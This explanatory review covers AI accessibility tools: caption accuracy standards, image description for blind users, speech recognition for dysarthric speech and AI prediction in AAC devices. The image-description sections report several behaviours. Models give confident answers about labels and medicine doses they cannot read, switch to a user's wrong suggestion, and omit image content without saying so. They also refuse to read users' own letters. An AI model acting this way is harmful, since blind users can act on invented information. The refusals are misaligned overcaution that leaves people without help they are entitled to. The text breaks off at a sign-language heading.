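As of late 2026, the United States has no numerical standard for the accuracy of television captions. The FCC's quality rules, in place since 2014, cover accuracy, synchronisation with the sound, completeness and placement. *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2026), an FCC order from August, reduced the paperwork for some programme makers but left their captioning duties unchanged. Others have proposed that the United States use NER, a measure of caption accuracy.

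Canada sets numerical accuracy standards for live captions. Its regulator used to require English captions to match 95% of the spoken words, but broadcasters acknowledged that none of them complied and argued that the target was often impossible. A working group of broadcasters, captioning companies and deaf and hard-of-hearing people's associations then tested NER, and since March 2020 live English programmes have had to score at least 98 on it. For live French programmes, the required accuracy rate is 85%.

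Each Canadian broadcaster must score the captions on two live programmes a month, and it chooses the programmes itself. One captioning company warned that broadcasters would pick their best-captioned programmes and asked for random selection. The CRTC kept the existing system because nobody had reported problems with it. This was a weak reason, because outsiders would find it hard to tell if a broadcaster was picking its best programmes.

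Streaming services face looser requirements. In May 2026, the CRTC ordered them to caption all their original live programmes within a year, but set no accuracy rate for those captions (CRTC, 2026). Companies and accessibility groups had disagreed about how to measure accuracy, and one company objected that no other country used the Canadian version of NER. For now, the regulator will rely on complaints and annual reports. It noted that accessibility groups consider AI captions worse when no human oversees them.

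Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has adopted NER too. Ofcom's *The quality of live subtitling* required broadcasters to measure the speed and delay of subtitles as well as the number and type of errors. Ofcom picks the samples, so a broadcaster cannot choose its best programme. In the first results, according to BBC News' *Live TV subtitling is 'too slow', Ofcom says*, accuracy was good, but subtitles appeared an average of 5.6 seconds after the speech, against a recommended maximum of three.

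Regulators could check far more programmes if software did the scoring. *Using Generative-AI Speech-to-Text Output to Provide Automated Monitoring of Television Subtitles* (2026) describes a system that compares subtitles with an AI transcript across whole days of output, though it still needs human oversight. If the subtitles also come from automatic speech recognition, both systems may get the same name wrong, and the comparison will not detect the error.

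Thompson and colleagues worry more broadly that broadcasters will aim for whatever score a regulator adopts and neglect what viewers need. Viewers' ratings of the same clip also varied considerably, often with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale, so captions that suit the average viewer will suit many people badly. About half the participants moved the captions from their default position, which most American televisions do not allow.

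MITRE's *Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report* (2024) recommended measuring the accuracy, delay, punctuation and sound information of telephone captions, which show a caller what the other person is saying. Measuring captions afterwards does not help someone who can no longer follow a call to her doctor because automatic speech recognition has failed. TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024), from a law clinic at the University of Colorado, therefore argues that callers must be able to switch to a human captioner mid-call. Being free to choose another provider does not help them during the call.

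### Classrooms and meetings

Television is fairly easy for automatic speech recognition (ASR) because presenters speak clearly into good microphones. In a seminar, students talk over one another from the back of the room and use terms that are rare outside their subject. Delay also matters more in a seminar, because much of a television audience only has to follow along, while a lag of even two seconds can make a deaf student miss her turn to speak.

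Because trained captioners are scarce and expensive, Kuhn and colleagues tested having untrained people correct ASR captions as they appear. Sixty students and researchers at a German university worked in groups of three to correct the captions of a ten-minute science video, while another 15 people only watched it. The corrections lowered the WER from 9.3% to an average of 6.2%, a reduction of about a third.

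The video contained 1,381 words, so the groups cut the number of errors from about 128 to about 86, which still leaves roughly eight a minute. But the editors probably fixed the errors that mattered most, since they also corrected some punctuation and capitals, which the researchers had told them to ignore. How the groups divided the work made no significant difference. Giving some editors a delay of 10 or 20 seconds did not help either, which is good because readers want captions quickly.

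To find out whether the improvement would matter to readers, the researchers showed 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people the same video, with different caption error rates in different parts. They found captions with a WER of about 5% significantly easier to understand than captions with about 10%. The corrected captions' WER falls between these levels, closer to 5%. However, none of the participants saw the corrected captions, so the benefit is an inference from two separate experiments.

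The participants also cared about who made the captions. Most described bad experiences with ASR, and one said that "a human being should still stand between AI and us". They were more forgiving of human captioners' mistakes. A university that replaces its captioners with software may therefore meet resistance even if the error rate stays the same.

Correcting captions is hard work, and the editors learned less from the video than the people who only watched. They answered an average of 4 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for the others, and 33 of them said they could not follow the content at all. A lecturer should therefore not ask a deaf student's classmates to correct the captions during class, because they would miss the lecture. The university would need separate editors, and hiring three for every lecture may not save much money. Their job would also be harder than that of the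 editors in the study, who worked with a clean recording of one professional speaker.

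## How reliable are AI image descriptions for blind people?

AI descriptions of whole photos are now mostly accurate, but answers to questions about details are much less reliable, particularly for printed text. In the most detailed field study so far, fewer than one in ten descriptions contained anything false, but more than a fifth of the answers to follow-up questions did. That study used a 2024 model, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of a 2026 model.

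### From a photo to a conversation

In most image description apps, a blind user takes a photo, hears a description and then asks about anything it left out. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a research app called VisionPal that works this way. They modelled it on Microsoft's Seeing AI and on Be My AI, part of an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. VisionPal sends the photo to a multimodal model with an instruction to describe it in one sentence that a blind person would find useful. When the user asks a question, the app sends the same photo again with the whole conversation so far. The user therefore has to take another picture to find out about something the first one doesn't show, such as an expiry date on the other side of a carton.

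Blind people cannot check the screen before taking a photo. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind people. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, identified the product correctly in 98% of the clear photos. Its accuracy fell to 75% on photos with faults such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and to 69% on those with several faults. The researchers kept only photos that sighted people could still make out, so the models missed information that was visible, and some photos taken in daily life are worse than those tested.

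Blur can make a 3 look like an 8, and bad framing can cut "low sodium" off a soup label. On a can or a pill bottle, the text curves away from the camera and continues around the back. Small print gives the model fewer pixels for each letter. Garg and colleagues found that rounded labels and nutrition facts panels lowered accuracy. In an older test cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the effect was much larger. Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, read every word of flat print such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

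Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe images. Most needed two or three photos to get what they wanted, and two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Seeing AI beeps to help users aim, and Be My AI may suggest taking another picture, but respondents had mixed opinions of both features. One pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and that calling a photo poor is not enough, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it."

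The error respondents reported most often was an accurate description that left out what they needed, such as which kind of beans was in the can. Outright mistakes varied in how easy they were to catch. One app identified green beans as spark plugs, which was obviously wrong. Another made a mistake that was harder to notice, identifying canned pears as canned peaches, and the respondent's husband was severely allergic to peaches.

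### Why a model fills the gaps

A multimodal model generates its answer a word at a time, using the image, the question and patterns it learned in training. A clear image usually determines the answer. When a label is too blurred to read, the model still produces a plausible sentence from the learned patterns, worded as confidently as a correct one. If that sentence states something that isn't in the image, researchers call it a hallucination.

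*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind woman who held two seasoning bottles up to the camera, with the ingredients out of view, and asked ChatGPT what they were. It listed what such seasonings usually contain. When she asked it to check the label, it repeated much the same list and then asked whether she could read the label herself. The list may well have been right, but someone with an allergy needs to know what is in the particular bottle.

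Newer models still do this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, on 522 questions about images and videos after removing the images and videos. One question was whether a musician could touch the director without standing up. The model answered that the director was too far away, which happened to be correct. It got only four questions right on all three attempts, and 67 right at least once. The results show that a leading model can give reasons based on a scene it never received. The test was deliberately unfair, so it doesn't measure how often app users hear invented answers.

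Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on people's ratings is part of the cause, because raters may prefer a helpful-sounding answer to an admission of uncertainty. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Two weeks with VisionPal

In their diary study, 20 people, 13 blind and seven with low vision, spent two weeks in late 2024 using VisionPal, an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants used it to read their post, judge whether pomegranates were ripe and, in one case, watch a guide dog from a treadmill. They produced 551 diary entries and asked a total of 626 follow-up questions in 375 of them. The researchers checked the app's descriptions and answers against the photos.

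A description scored 3 if it contained no hallucinations, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.91, and 505 descriptions scored 3. These results are impressive, but the scoring was generous, because a one-sentence description has few chances to be wrong and omissions weren't penalized. "A package of meat" would have scored 3 even if the user needed to know whether it was pork chops or neck bones.

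Follow-up questions were a harder test. The researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photo, and 156 of those were requests to read text or graphics.

| Response | All answerable questions (549) | Text and graphics (156) | Other questions (393) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 63.0% | 41.0% | 71.8% |
| Wholly or partly false | 22.2% | 34.6% | 17.3% |
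| Refused | 10.8% | 17.9% | 7.9% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 4.0% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

The app gave fully correct answers to only 56.6% of the answerable questions. Excluding refusals, technical failures and ignored questions, 26% of its answers contained something false. Both figures leave out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photo, where the app should have said so. The researchers noticed that when text was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident answer anyway.

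The false answers about text included wrong cooking times, portion sizes and medicine doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, both of which are believable doses. The app's answers were correct 77% of the time for visual features such as colour and 58% of the time for identifying objects.

Participants nevertheless rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76, and gave low satisfaction scores to fewer than 7% of the entries they rated. Low scores tended to follow errors they could discover. One man gave the lowest score after the app misread his seat number on a plane. Another asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app said there was none, but a friend nearby could see it. Errors that nobody discovers do not lower the ratings, so high satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

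The researchers had asked participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Yet *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early report on 60 of the entries, found that some used it to identify medicines and get advice about doses. All the participants already used similar apps, and beginners might take worse photos or be slower to spot a wrong answer.

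### Progress since the older captioning software

The same group ran an earlier diary study with software that predated large language models. Of the 316 descriptions in that study, 31.96% were fully accurate, and the average score was 1.96 out of 3. Satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5. Trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.07 for VisionPal after conversion to the same scale.

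The improvement is real but smaller than the accuracy scores suggest. To score 3 in the earlier study, a description had to match how a human would describe the scene, whereas in the later study it only had to avoid hallucinations. Some of the rise from 32% to 92% must therefore come from the easier test. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, though they came from different people in each study. Users of the older software were especially dissatisfied when they wanted to know about a visual feature, such as the colour of a shirt, and describing such features is now one of the things these models do best.

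Models are still weak at reading text in images. It is hard to say whether they make fewer errors on follow-up questions than older software did, because the older software didn't let users ask any. Asking questions is a big advantage for users, but it also leads them to the small details that the model is most likely to get wrong.

### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o is long out of date. The closest thing to an update is *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses 530 videos from blind and low-vision people and 231 staged by trained annotators. On questions about the videos, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and GPT-4o 56.6. GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score.

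All three models came out before 2026. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a 2026 model with blind users or on photos they took. The newest models probably read a blurred label better than GPT-4o did. But Garg and colleagues found a gap of more than 20 percentage points between a single model's results on clear and faulty photos, so sellers need more than a score on ordinary test images to show that a model is reliable for blind people.

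### Live video

Live video lets the user talk to the model while the phone's camera is running, instead of taking a still photo. Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's video mode, released in December 2024, with six blind people and two with low vision. Four of the nine tasks they designed involved objects, such as sorting spray bottles by brand and scent. The other five involved places, such as finding an umbrella in a room, a lift on an unfamiliar floor or a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary.

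ChatGPT did well when the object was clearly in view and still. It identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid another label, ChatGPT read it after advising the participant to tilt the bar away from the light. A woman with some sight in one eye found the building's entrance by walking towards a bright area that ChatGPT had pointed out.

ChatGPT did much worse when people needed a running description, because it responded only when someone spoke to it. One man said he would turn a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when the main label came into view. It agreed, but said nothing as he turned the bottle all the way round. A woman had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it. ChatGPT's directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It described a staircase behind one participant where there was none, and placed the lift behind a wooden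 door based on "typical building layouts." The app displayed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it.

ChatGPT also asked participants to look for signs or read labels, even after they said they were blind. It kept encouraging them when they were going the wrong way. One woman worried that it would cheerfully tell someone to keep going straight just as they were about to step off an edge.

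The study was small and reported no success rates, and the video mode may have improved since. But Liu and colleagues tested whether later models would warn of steps, obstacles and crossings without being asked, and found a similar weakness. GPT-5 scored highest, with 21.9 out of 100. For some navigation tasks, a narrower tool may work better. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, cites a test in which users of smart glasses reached for objects. A system running locally was faster than a cloud-based multimodal model and less prone to the hallucinations that produced wrong directions.

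### Giving users more control

Some of these problems might ease if users could tell the model what they want. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) taught 11 blind people five ways to steer Be My AI. Participants could rate an answer as helpful or not, ask for more or less detail, state their goal, explain their reasoning, or describe the thing they were looking for. They practised in 55 lab interactions, then recorded 363 more over ten days of daily life.

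Participants constantly complained about the length of the app's responses. In the diaries, a typical interaction contained ten words from the user and 160 from the app. Be My AI also did not accept a question with the first photo, so a woman looking for her keys had to listen to a description of the room before she could ask about them. Six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation.

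Participants mostly asked ordinary questions, which felt more natural than the techniques they had learned, though many liked stating a goal or breaking a task into steps. One woman told the app that she was blind and could not see what was in the frame, and it began to describe where things were in relation to one another. But the study did not compare accuracy with and without these techniques. Participants used them most in their longest conversations, which had mixed results, perhaps because they were already struggling.

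Participants reported at least 286 of the 363 diary interactions as successful, or 79%. This is much higher than VisionPal's 56.6%, but participants judged their own success, so a wrong answer they believed could count as a success. A few accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs. Other mistakes were easier to catch, such as an implausibly old expiry date on a bag of salad. When the information was missing from the photo or unreadable, taking more photos solved the problem about two-thirds of the time.

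Challenging a wrong answer also seemed to work, though the app may simply have accepted the user's suggestion. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked whether the label actually read $69.99, and the app corrected its answer. In the live video study, ChatGPT correctly identified two bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether they might be peppermint citrus, it switched to that wrong answer and cited the label as confirmation. If a model accepts users' suggestions whether they are right or wrong, users need another way to check its answers.

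### Refusals and censored descriptions

Refusing to answer is safer than giving a wrong dose, because the user at least knows she has no answer. But she still cannot read her letter, so it makes sense to count refusals as failures when the photo contains the answer. Counting both refusals and false answers, VisionPal failed on 33% of answerable questions and 53% of those about text and graphics.

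Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues added no restrictions of their own, so the refusals came from OpenAI's model. They were also inconsistent, and so did not reliably protect privacy. The app read out one man's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar details on another participant's post. One woman could not get an answer about gender or eye colour, while two other people got descriptions of their own appearance. Another participant accidentally got round the restriction by misspelling his request.

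Some refusals are defensible. A stranger in the background of a photo has not agreed to be described, and identifying people by their faces raises even harder questions. But nearly half of VisionPal's refusals concerned text, and sighted people read their own letters without asking anyone's permission. Refusing can also reduce the user's privacy, because someone whose app won't read a medical letter may have to ask a human helper. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they would mostly or always use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, and some were embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a human helper.

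Be My AI would not advise on medicines and referred people to professionals, which Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues consider appropriate. But reading out the dose printed on a packet is not advice, and a user may need this done every day.

There is less evidence about adult or other sensitive images, but one participant in the same study, a lawyer, found that Be My AI had left out parts of a picture as "inappropriate." He wanted it to describe everything visible "as objectively and neutrally as possible," and began asking about pictures piece by piece. Silent omissions are arguably worse than refusals, because users who don't know that something is missing have no reason to ask about it. A participant in the live video study had learned from another app that he had to mention his blindness to get descriptions of people, which means that users who don't know to do this get less information from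 the same photo.

Users disagree about what an app should do when it is unsure. One VisionPal participant wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats", while a man in the live video study preferred no information to misleading information. The 19 blind and low-vision users interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) preferred to ask a person about medical, financial and navigation matters. An app could suit both users who want guesses and users who don't by reading whatever is legible, marking the rest as a guess and letting them choose whether to hear guesses. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for grading answers to blind users, counts a definite answer to a blurry image as a failure. VisionPal sometimes refused to read legible letters and guessed at text that nobody could have read.

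## Do speech recognition and AI communication aids work for people with speech disabilities?

Commercial speech recognition works well for people with mild speech disabilities and badly for people with severe ones. Training a recogniser on a person's own recordings can cut its errors by more than half. AI can suggest whole sentences to people who type instead of speaking, and the few disabled people who have tried this in studies wrote faster. But a suggested sentence may differ from what the person meant, and the listener usually cannot tell.

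### Why ordinary recognisers fail

Dysarthria is speech that is hard to understand because a condition such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke affects the muscles or nerves used in speaking. The speaker may blur consonants, distort vowels, or talk very slowly or very fast.

Very few of the recordings used to train recognisers come from people with dysarthria. If a man's "t" usually sounds close to a "d", his family adjusts without thinking, but the software picks the closest-sounding word it was trained on. It also uses the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. This helps when the rest of the sentence is clear, but less when most of the words are unclear, because the surrounding words are also guesses.

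Dysarthric speech has patterns that a listener can learn. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, give their own history as evidence. When Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, was a student in Fernando Lobo's database course, a classmate had to repeat his questions because Lobo could not understand them. Lobo now understands him almost perfectly. A model can probably learn a person's speech patterns too, given enough examples.

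### Eight commercial services

In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) tested services that a developer of communication aids might buy. They used 732 recordings from TORGO, a public collection of dysarthric speech. The eight speakers had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. On 17 and 18 September 2025, the researchers sent the recordings to four conventional ASR services and four multimodal models, without tuning any of them to the speakers.

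| Severity | Speakers | Recordings | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

The leading services had a word error rate of about 1 to 2% on mild dysarthria, as low as their rate on typical speech. On severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51%. By default, the multimodal models did no better there than conventional speech recognition, even though they are good at inferring what someone probably meant.

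The averages for speakers with severe dysarthria hide wide variation between recordings and between people. The services transcribed about 10% of these speakers' recordings perfectly and got 28% completely wrong. Averaged across all eight services, the word error rate was 49% for one speaker and 78% for another, so someone with severe dysarthria would have to try a product to find out whether it worked for them.

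Some errors were obvious. GPT-4o turned "Usually minus several buttons" into a line that looked like Welsh, and it produced another language for 38 of the 284 severe recordings. Telling it to transcribe the English word for word lowered its word error rate on the severe recordings from 60% to about 53%, but similar instructions did not reliably help Google's Gemini models. Other errors would be much harder to notice because the transcript was a plausible sentence. When one speaker said, "The misguided souls have lost their way," GPT-4o wrote, "The soldiers have lost."

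Eight speakers are too few to establish a typical error rate for any level of severity, especially with only two people in the mild group. The researchers also left out recordings of one or two words, so readers can infer little from the results about commands such as "stop". The models are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published the same test with the newest commercial services.

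*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) evaluated other models using 11,218 recordings rated for severity from 1 (the normal range) to 5. Accuracy fell most steeply between ratings 2 and 3, so people can have difficulty using these models well before their speech is severely affected. Training the models to use context as well as sound corrected some words, but one model introduced about as many new errors as it fixed.

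### Training on many disabled speakers

Models perform much better when their training includes dysarthric speech. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, reached a word error rate of 6.38% on TORGO with research models built for dysarthric speech. That figure covers the whole test, so it isn't comparable with the 51% for severe speakers alone.

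For years, researchers had few recordings to work with, and the largest suitable English collection had 22 hours of speech from 16 people. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, has since collected far more, and in 2025 it invited teams to compete at transcribing its recordings. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 415 hours from 524 people. The final test used speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. An unmodified version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 17.82%. Twelve of the 22 teams did better, and the winning team's rate was 8.11%.

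This is a large improvement, but about three-quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the result is much weaker evidence for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

A second challenge in 2026 had a better mix of speakers, as only 13 of the 193 people in the test set had Parkinson's. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, entered a public recogniser they had trained on about 950 hours of disabled people's speech. Its WER was 11.69%, compared with 21.53% for the organisers' baseline. The 2025 winner had a lower WER, but it was tested on different speakers, so the difference does not show that the technology has got worse.

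Nguyen and colleagues also looked separately at the 26 speakers whose speech an ordinary recogniser transcribed least accurately. On new sentences, training cut the share of wrong characters from 51.9% to 30.6%. These speakers gained the most, but the remaining errors would still leave many sentences unreadable.

Testing a speech recogniser on sentences from its training data can overstate its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that, for speakers who were not in the training data, the model got 2.58% of characters wrong when the sentence had appeared in training and 6.42% when it was new. Part of the gap arose because the repeated sentences were often short commands. Buyers should still ask whether a seller's test reused training sentences, since people in conversation mostly say new ones.

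Speed is less of a problem. The team's faster live versions ran on ordinary processors and produced the final text about half a second after the person stopped speaking. It is untested whether people could use the results in daily life, and Nguyen and colleagues say such systems should support human communication partners, not replace them.

### Tuning a recogniser to one person

A recogniser can also be trained to transcribe one person's speech. The speaker reads sentences aloud to provide recordings with known text. Software then repeatedly compares the model's output with that text and adjusts the model to reduce errors. Some recordings are kept out of training and used to check when further training stops helping. Finally, the speaker records new sentences to test whether the model has learned their speech patterns rather than just memorised the training sentences.

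Condado adapted Whisper to his own speech in the late summer of 2026. He wrote and recorded 765 passages in Portuguese, about three hours and 22 minutes of speech, using a webcam microphone in his office. He trained two versions of Whisper on a desktop computer with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Lobo, who had not seen the training sentences, wrote 100 others for the test, and Condado recorded them on a different day.

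The larger model's word error rate fell from 30.4% to 12.4%, or about one error for every eight words, and the smaller model's fell from 49.2% to 17.0%. Condado then built a phone app called AVoz, which sends his speech to his own computer and plays the recognised words in a synthetic voice. This takes 1.85 seconds on average over a local network. He has used the app to order coffee and to explain research ideas to a collaborator who does not understand his speech.

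This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, who is an experienced programmer. The app works noticeably worse in noisy places, where he would often need it. Condado and Lobo have not yet measured how well strangers understand him when he uses it, so their view that it works in conversation is based on his own use.

They argue that word error rate (WER) alone cannot show whether a recogniser is useful to someone with a speech disability. If Condado says "I want ice cream" and the model writes "I want I scream", the WER is 50%, but the synthetic voice sounds right, so the listener doesn't notice the error. A transcript with a low WER can also contain serious errors. They cite earlier work by Koenecke and colleagues in which Whisper sometimes invented whole phrases, more often for speakers with aphasia, a disorder of language rather than of the speech muscles.

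In one example from the 2025 challenge, the transcript with the lower WER was the worse one. A speaker asked, "How do you spell exercise?" One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", with one word wrong out of five. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which had twice the WER, but most people would know what the speaker wanted. Zheng and colleagues also scored meaning for this reason, although the two measures nearly always agreed across whole systems.

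Three hours of recording is a lot to ask of someone who finds speaking tiring. *EvolveCaptions*, the system that relies on corrections from hearing partners, needs much less. It turns the corrections into short sentences for the speaker to record and retrains on the recordings. Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers recorded for about five minutes on average, and their WER fell by a median of 27% between the first and last of five rounds. But they were reading from scripts, and they still found the work effortful.

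Some people who can type still want these tools. Condado types slowly and finds that most people will not wait. He also prefers his own voice, which listeners still hear before the synthetic one. The German man in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), whose personal recogniser reached a word error rate below 10%, also prefers speaking because it lets him talk to people face to face.

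### From a few letters to a sentence

Other people cannot rely on speech at all, and many of them type into an AAC device that speaks for them. Most people talk at over 150 words a minute, but someone who types by looking at letters on a screen usually manages fewer than ten. Every letter also adds to their eye strain. AAC devices have long predicted the next word, and large language models can now suggest whole sentences.

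*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a Google system that lets users type only the first letter of each word. To say "I saw him play in the bedroom", a user types "ishpitb". The model uses those letters and the conversation so far to propose five sentences that fit. The user picks one, and the device speaks it.

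If none of the five sentences is right, she can spell out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model suggests new sentences. If one sentence is nearly right but has "backyard" instead of "bedroom", she can select the wrong word and see others that begin with the same letter. If neither method works, she can spell everything out. She needs that option because names and unusual words are hard to predict, and an aid that could produce only likely sentences would prevent her from saying anything surprising.

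Cai and colleagues first simulated a user who never misses a correct suggestion. SpeakFaster saved this user 66% of keystrokes and an ordinary predictive keyboard saved 48%, so SpeakFaster required about a third fewer actions. The paper's abstract reports 57% more savings, which does not follow from these two rates. The letters alone were enough for about two-thirds of the sentences when the model had access to what had just been said, but for only about half as many when it did not. The speed therefore depends partly on giving the system the other person's words. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, point out that nobody yet knows whether AAC users, or the people around them, want a device that listens to their conversations.

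Two eye typists with ALS then tried the system and wrote 29 to 60% faster than with their usual predictions. Nineteen people who did not use AAC tried it on a phone and saved many keystrokes, but their speed changed little, probably because reading five suggestions takes time. That time is well spent when each letter takes a second of staring, but much less so for someone who types quickly by thumb. The gain for eye typists looks real, but the evidence comes from only two people.

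The longest trial, reported in *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025), had only one participant. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used AAC full-time for over a decade, saved his side of seven months of conversations, 19,764 messages, and trained a model to write like him. He then used the model for three months and accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied enormously, and he may have accepted suggestions mostly when he had something predictable to say.

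The suggestions were good when he was explaining his research but useless when he was late for a flight. At one meeting they supplied 74 words and, he felt, made him "shine" in front of colleagues. At the airport he rejected all 130 that appeared. He types on a full keyboard, much faster than someone who types with their eyes, so a person for whom each letter takes more effort might well accept suggestions more often.

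### Whose words are they?

Suppose a woman in hospital types "iwtgh" to mean "I want to go home." The device might offer "I want to get help," which fits the letters just as well. If she selects it by mistake, or because she is too tired to keep looking, the nurse hears a sensible sentence and acts on it, whereas a misspelled message would have prompted a question.

Frisch and colleagues suggest that people may accept longer predictions as they tire, and that a device could offer more of them then. This would save effort, but it would also give the model the most influence when the user is least able to check it. They argue that researchers should never report words per minute without also measuring whether the words were what the person wanted to say. In laboratory studies, participants often copy set phrases, so this question doesn't arise. Frisch and colleagues would also have participants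 write their own messages and later use their logs to rate how well the AI's sentences matched what they meant.

A suggestion can also change what someone decides to say. Weinberg was once describing a study when the model suggested adding that the study's author "later analyzed the themes in the responses." He had not planned to say this, but it was accurate and he accepted it. He did not mind, but he also noticed that the model's suggestions steered conversations towards familiar subjects. They sometimes mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself to other academics.

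Listeners can make the opposite mistake and credit the AI with words that the person wrote. One friend told Weinberg, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." At the time, about 98% of his messages contained no accepted suggestions. This mistake could be as damaging as a wrong sentence for a person whom others already underestimate. Telling listeners which words came from the AI may not solve the problem, because Weinberg's friends often read his screen as he typed, and some mistook suggestions for his own words before he had accepted them.

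AAC users disagree about whether AI's help is worth the drawbacks. Weinberg and colleagues describe their earlier study on humour, in which some users were glad to give up some control over the wording to get a joke out in time. That makes sense, since a joke that comes a minute late usually fails. Others worried about authenticity and AI changing how they saw themselves. In a study by Valencia and colleagues, AAC users feared that people would think them lazy or inauthentic for using AI responses.

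People were changing AAC users' words long before AI. Jamie Preece, who has cerebral palsy and is the first author of *Making my voice and owning its future* (Preece, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), relied on others for 36 years to interpret his speech and gestures. When he swore about someone, the person relaying it might say only that "Jamie doesn't like him." He now has several pages of swear words on his device. He also likes his partner to speak for him in meetings, because looking at her can be faster than using the device. He seems to mind losing control of his words more than having help with them.

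Several designs try to keep that control with the user. Weinberg's app showed each suggestion in grey after the cursor, and he could accept it up to any word. If he kept typing, the suggestion disappeared, and he could also turn suggestions off. He removed swearing and dark jokes from the training data because he wanted to decide for himself when to use them, but this meant the model learned a politer version of him. Even before the training, he had censored himself because he knew the app was saving his words, and he once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour.

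Preece keeps control of his words without a predictive model. He rebuilt his device's pages from scratch with phrases he chose, including 21 ways to ask for tea. Stored phrases cannot cover everything he might want to say, but he knows the exact wording of each one.

### The voice that speaks them

Many AAC users also have to choose their voice from a short list. Preece and many of his friends use one called Graham, and he notes that someone else in a meeting can get the credit for his idea because they sound the same. When a company released a Yorkshire voice, people assumed he would want it, but he is from Barnsley, and to him the accent was from the wrong part of Yorkshire.

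AI can copy a voice from recordings, which helps people who record their speech before they lose it but is much less useful to people who have never spoken clearly. It can also create a voice from a written description. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 AAC users, after excluding more than 600 fraudulent or unverifiable responses. About 64% rated the available voices positively, but 57% gave low ratings for ease of personalisation. The eight non-binary respondents were less satisfied than the rest, and one used a child's voice as the closest to neutral. These numbers are small, but the complaints were specific. For example, Spanish speakers could not find a Mexican or Argentine voice.

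Weinberg, who grew up in Argentina, had sounded like someone from elsewhere for more than ten years before he used ElevenLabs to make a voice with the right accent. The new voice made him unexpectedly happy, but after the company updated its model, the voice began to change accent mid-sentence. Preece chose a voice called Graham from those that came with his device because it was "the least unsuitable". Twelve years later, he says he wouldn't change it.

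## Can AI translation stand in for a sign language interpreter?

AI can turn some signing into usable English text, but nobody has shown that it can do an interpreter's job. The best-known tool, which Google released in August 2026, translates in only one direction, and Google limits it to low-stakes uses. Deaf organisations are mostly open to such tools, but they object when a hospital or court uses one instead of booking an interpreter.

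### Why captions are not enough

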